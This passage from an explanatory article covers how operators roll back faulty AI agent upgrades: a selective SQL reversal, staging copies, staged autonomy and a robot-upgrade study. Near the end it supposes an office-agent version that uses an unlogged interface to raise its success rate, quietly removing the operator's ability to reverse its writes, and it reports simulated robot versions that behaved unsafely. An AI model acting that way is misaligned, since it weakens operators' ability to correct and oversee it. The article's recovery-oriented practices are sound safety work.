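The operator could restore the whole register as it was at 09:00. Alternatively, the operator could reverse only version 2's writes, leaving any field that someone has changed since. If the agent's software logs each write with its old value, new value and version, one PostgreSQL command does this:

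```sql
UPDATE Suppliers s
SET TermsDays = w.OldValue
FROM AgentWrites w
WHERE w.SupplierId = s.Id
  AND w.FieldName = 'TermsDays'
  AND w.AgentVersion = 2
  AND s.TermsDays = w.NewValue;
```

The last condition protects Omar's 45 days, because the field no longer contains the 60 that version 2 wrote. The methods compare as follows:

| Field | Restore to 09:00 | Reverse version 2's writes | Reverse them and what followed from them |
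|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen Paper, terms | Right | Right | Right |
| Larsen Paper, bank account | Old account | Right | Right |
| Toft Tools, terms | Right | Right | Right |
| Toft Tools, payment date | Right | A month late | Right |
| Novak Print, terms | 30 instead of 45 | Right | Right |

The full restore loses the new bank account, as restoring a memory snapshot did. Selective reversal keeps the staff's work but misses the payment date, because the payment agent wrote it. To find the date, the operator needs a record of what each agent read before writing, like the links between memories in the MEMOREPAIR design. That record would still omit decisions that people made after reading the wrong terms.

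If version 2 changed the same field several times, the operator has to use the command to reverse those writes one by one, newest first. The command would also overwrite a correct value if Omar had confirmed 60 days with a supplier and saved the record without changing the number. Logging people's writes as well would prevent that overwrite.

Delay makes selective reversal harder. Suppose the agent made 400 writes, and each day someone else edits 5 percent of the fields that nobody has edited since. After one day, 20 of the writes need a person's judgment. After ten days, about 160 do (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent).

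Git's revert command does much the same for files in version control. It undoes one commit and keeps the later ones, but if those changed the same lines, it stops so a person can resolve the conflict. Anthropic also tells users to rely on Git for the subagent edits that its checkpoints don't capture.

### Two upgrades of agent software

Published accounts of upgrades to agent software are rare, but two from 2026 show different problems. *Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026), a design manual from July, describes an add-on for teams of Claude Code agents. When a session ends, Claude Code can resume the lead agent but not its teammates. The add-on saves each agent's role, notes and unfinished tasks in files so that a new agent can take over.

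The add-on's software is in the same project folder as those notes, so an upgrade has to replace the software without changing the notes. Wang gives each path a fixed owner, and upgrades never change the paths that belong to the user. An upgrade across several versions runs one migration script per version. Each step ends by recording the new version number, so a failed upgrade can continue from the last finished step.

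Two consecutive early releases shipped without their migration scripts, which broke the chain of migrations. The release program now blocks a version unless its script exists and is valid code, among other checks. This would catch a missing script but not one that converts the data wrongly. The notes have weaker protection because only a written convention keeps the code that saves them consistent with the code that reads them. Wang warns that changing one without the other would silently weaken recovery. The manual includes no measurements, and its scripts migrate data only to newer versions.

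The add-on also depends on the version of Claude Code, because the interface for agent teams changed in version 2.1.178. Release 0.1.0 of the add-on is for older versions, and later releases are for newer ones. A user who rolled Claude Code back past that change would presumably have to return to release 0.1.0 too, and use it with notes written by a later release.

The other account is of a rollback that worked. Cai (2026), in *When Startup Checks Lie*, describes upgrading OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent, to version 2026.4.1. The installation, the restart and the first health checks all went well. In real use, requests to the language model then timed out repeatedly, in ordinary replies and in a review process that used several models. Cai had not found the cause but went back to version 2026.3.28:

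1. Make a fresh backup.
2. Install the earlier version.
3. Restart the program by hand.
4. Test one ordinary reply and one advanced task.
5. Watch the live log for a while.

The timeouts stopped. A warning about missing files made it seem that the rollback had damaged the installation, but a comparison with the official package showed that those files had never been part of it.

Cai reports no trouble with stored data, but the new version had run only briefly and had little time to write any. The report also covers only one person's installation. Cai now uses the software for about ten minutes after each upgrade, and rolls back if timeouts recur in both kinds of task within the first 10 to 15 minutes. This rule suits faults that appear as errors, but it would miss the fault in version 2 of the invoice agent, because a wrong payment term produces no error.

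### Carrying over the earlier practices

Several practices from databases and web services also suit agents, but people have tested them to very different degrees.

| Practice | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|
| Label each write with the agent's version and session | LangChain documents a version label for saved sessions. For shared records this is a proposal |
| Write to a branch or staging copy first | Dong and colleagues tested separate copies of files in a sandbox. For shared records this is a proposal |
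| Keep old formats readable | LangChain and Eino's developers advise or support it, without published measurements |
| Wait before promoting a version | Cai's account, and a simulated robot arm described below |

Labels are easy to add when the agent writes the data, but very hard to add afterward. Recording the session as well as the version helps because a fault may affect only sessions that used a certain tool or read a certain document. With both, an operator can reverse 30 writes, for example, instead of 3,000.

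A staging copy keeps a mistake from spreading. In the supplier example, version 2 could have written its three changes to a separate table for a person or an automatic check to approve later. The payment agent would never have read the 60-day value, and the operator could have withdrawn the changes by deleting three rows. Correct changes also take longer to reach everyone, though. The original record may change while a proposal waits, so the software has to check the old value again before it applies the new one.

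Several agents may also propose conflicting changes. Dong and colleagues describe BranchFS, a prototype that gives each attempt its own copy of the files and accepts the first one to commit. This suits several attempts at one task, but in a shared register two agents may each propose a correct change to a different field, so the software should compare fields instead of discarding the later proposal.

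### Giving agents more independence in stages

An operator may let an agent only suggest changes at first, then make them after approval, and eventually make them on its own. If the agent does badly, the operator can move it back a stage. That limits what the agent writes next, but whatever it wrote under the wider permission stays, and other people and programs continue to use it.

Paused sessions can resume under old permissions. LangChain shows how to add a policy check to a workflow without disturbing threads that started earlier. Each new thread gets a version label, and threads without one skip the check. This is sensible for an ordinary change in business rules. But if the operator adds the check because the agent has been making unsafe decisions, older threads will finish unchecked unless the operator also sends them through the check or stops them.

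Cleanup takes longer when an agent makes more unreviewed writes or a fault stays hidden longer. If the agent makes r unreviewed writes a day, staff notice a fault after L days, and they can review C writes a day, cleanup takes rL/C days. With 200 unreviewed writes a day, a ten-day delay and 400 reviews a day, that is five days. To finish within one day, a team can allow at most C/L = 40 unreviewed writes a day until it can notice faults sooner.

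*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), from the group that proposed the audit-first rule for robot upgrades, treats each new version of a robot's skill as a candidate. The candidate goes through compatibility checks and isolated tests, then runs beside the old version without controlling the arm. Only then can it take over, and the system continues to monitor it and can roll it back.

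One of the compatibility checks tests whether the system could still recover if the new version failed. Qin and colleagues call the loss of this ability recovery degradation. A new version may remove a rollback step, weaken a safe stop, or make failures harder to notice. In their example, a new version of a grasping skill succeeds more often but grips 40 percent harder and skips an alignment check. Each grasp stays within the safety limits, but the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check.

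An office agent could make recovery harder in the same way. Version 3 might complete more tasks than version 2 because it updates records through a faster interface that does not log the old values. Each update would be within the agent's permissions, and a comparison of success rates would favor version 3, but the operator could no longer reverse selected updates.

Qin and colleagues tested their process on a simulated arm and included some deliberately faulty versions among the candidates. After six rounds of upgrades, task success was 72.9 percent when every new version was installed directly and 67.4 percent with the checks, a difference that could be due to chance. But in the last round, an average of 60 percent of the activated versions behaved unsafely with direct installation, and none did with the checks.

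Even in a system designed for rollback, only 79.6 percent of 240 attempts succeeded. The researchers estimated that the figure would have been 58.3 percent without the recovery check, based on the full system's logs rather than a new run of the experiment. Their rollback replaces only the version of the skill, so anything the arm has already moved stays where it is.

Qin and colleagues restrict a version that recovers poorly, or require a person's approval, even if it performs well. An operator could apply the same rule to an office agent's permissions. Before letting the agent write without approval, the operator would have it make changes in a copy of the database while staff edit the same records, then withdraw its permission and try to reverse only the agent's writes. If the reversal fails, the agent should keep asking for approval.
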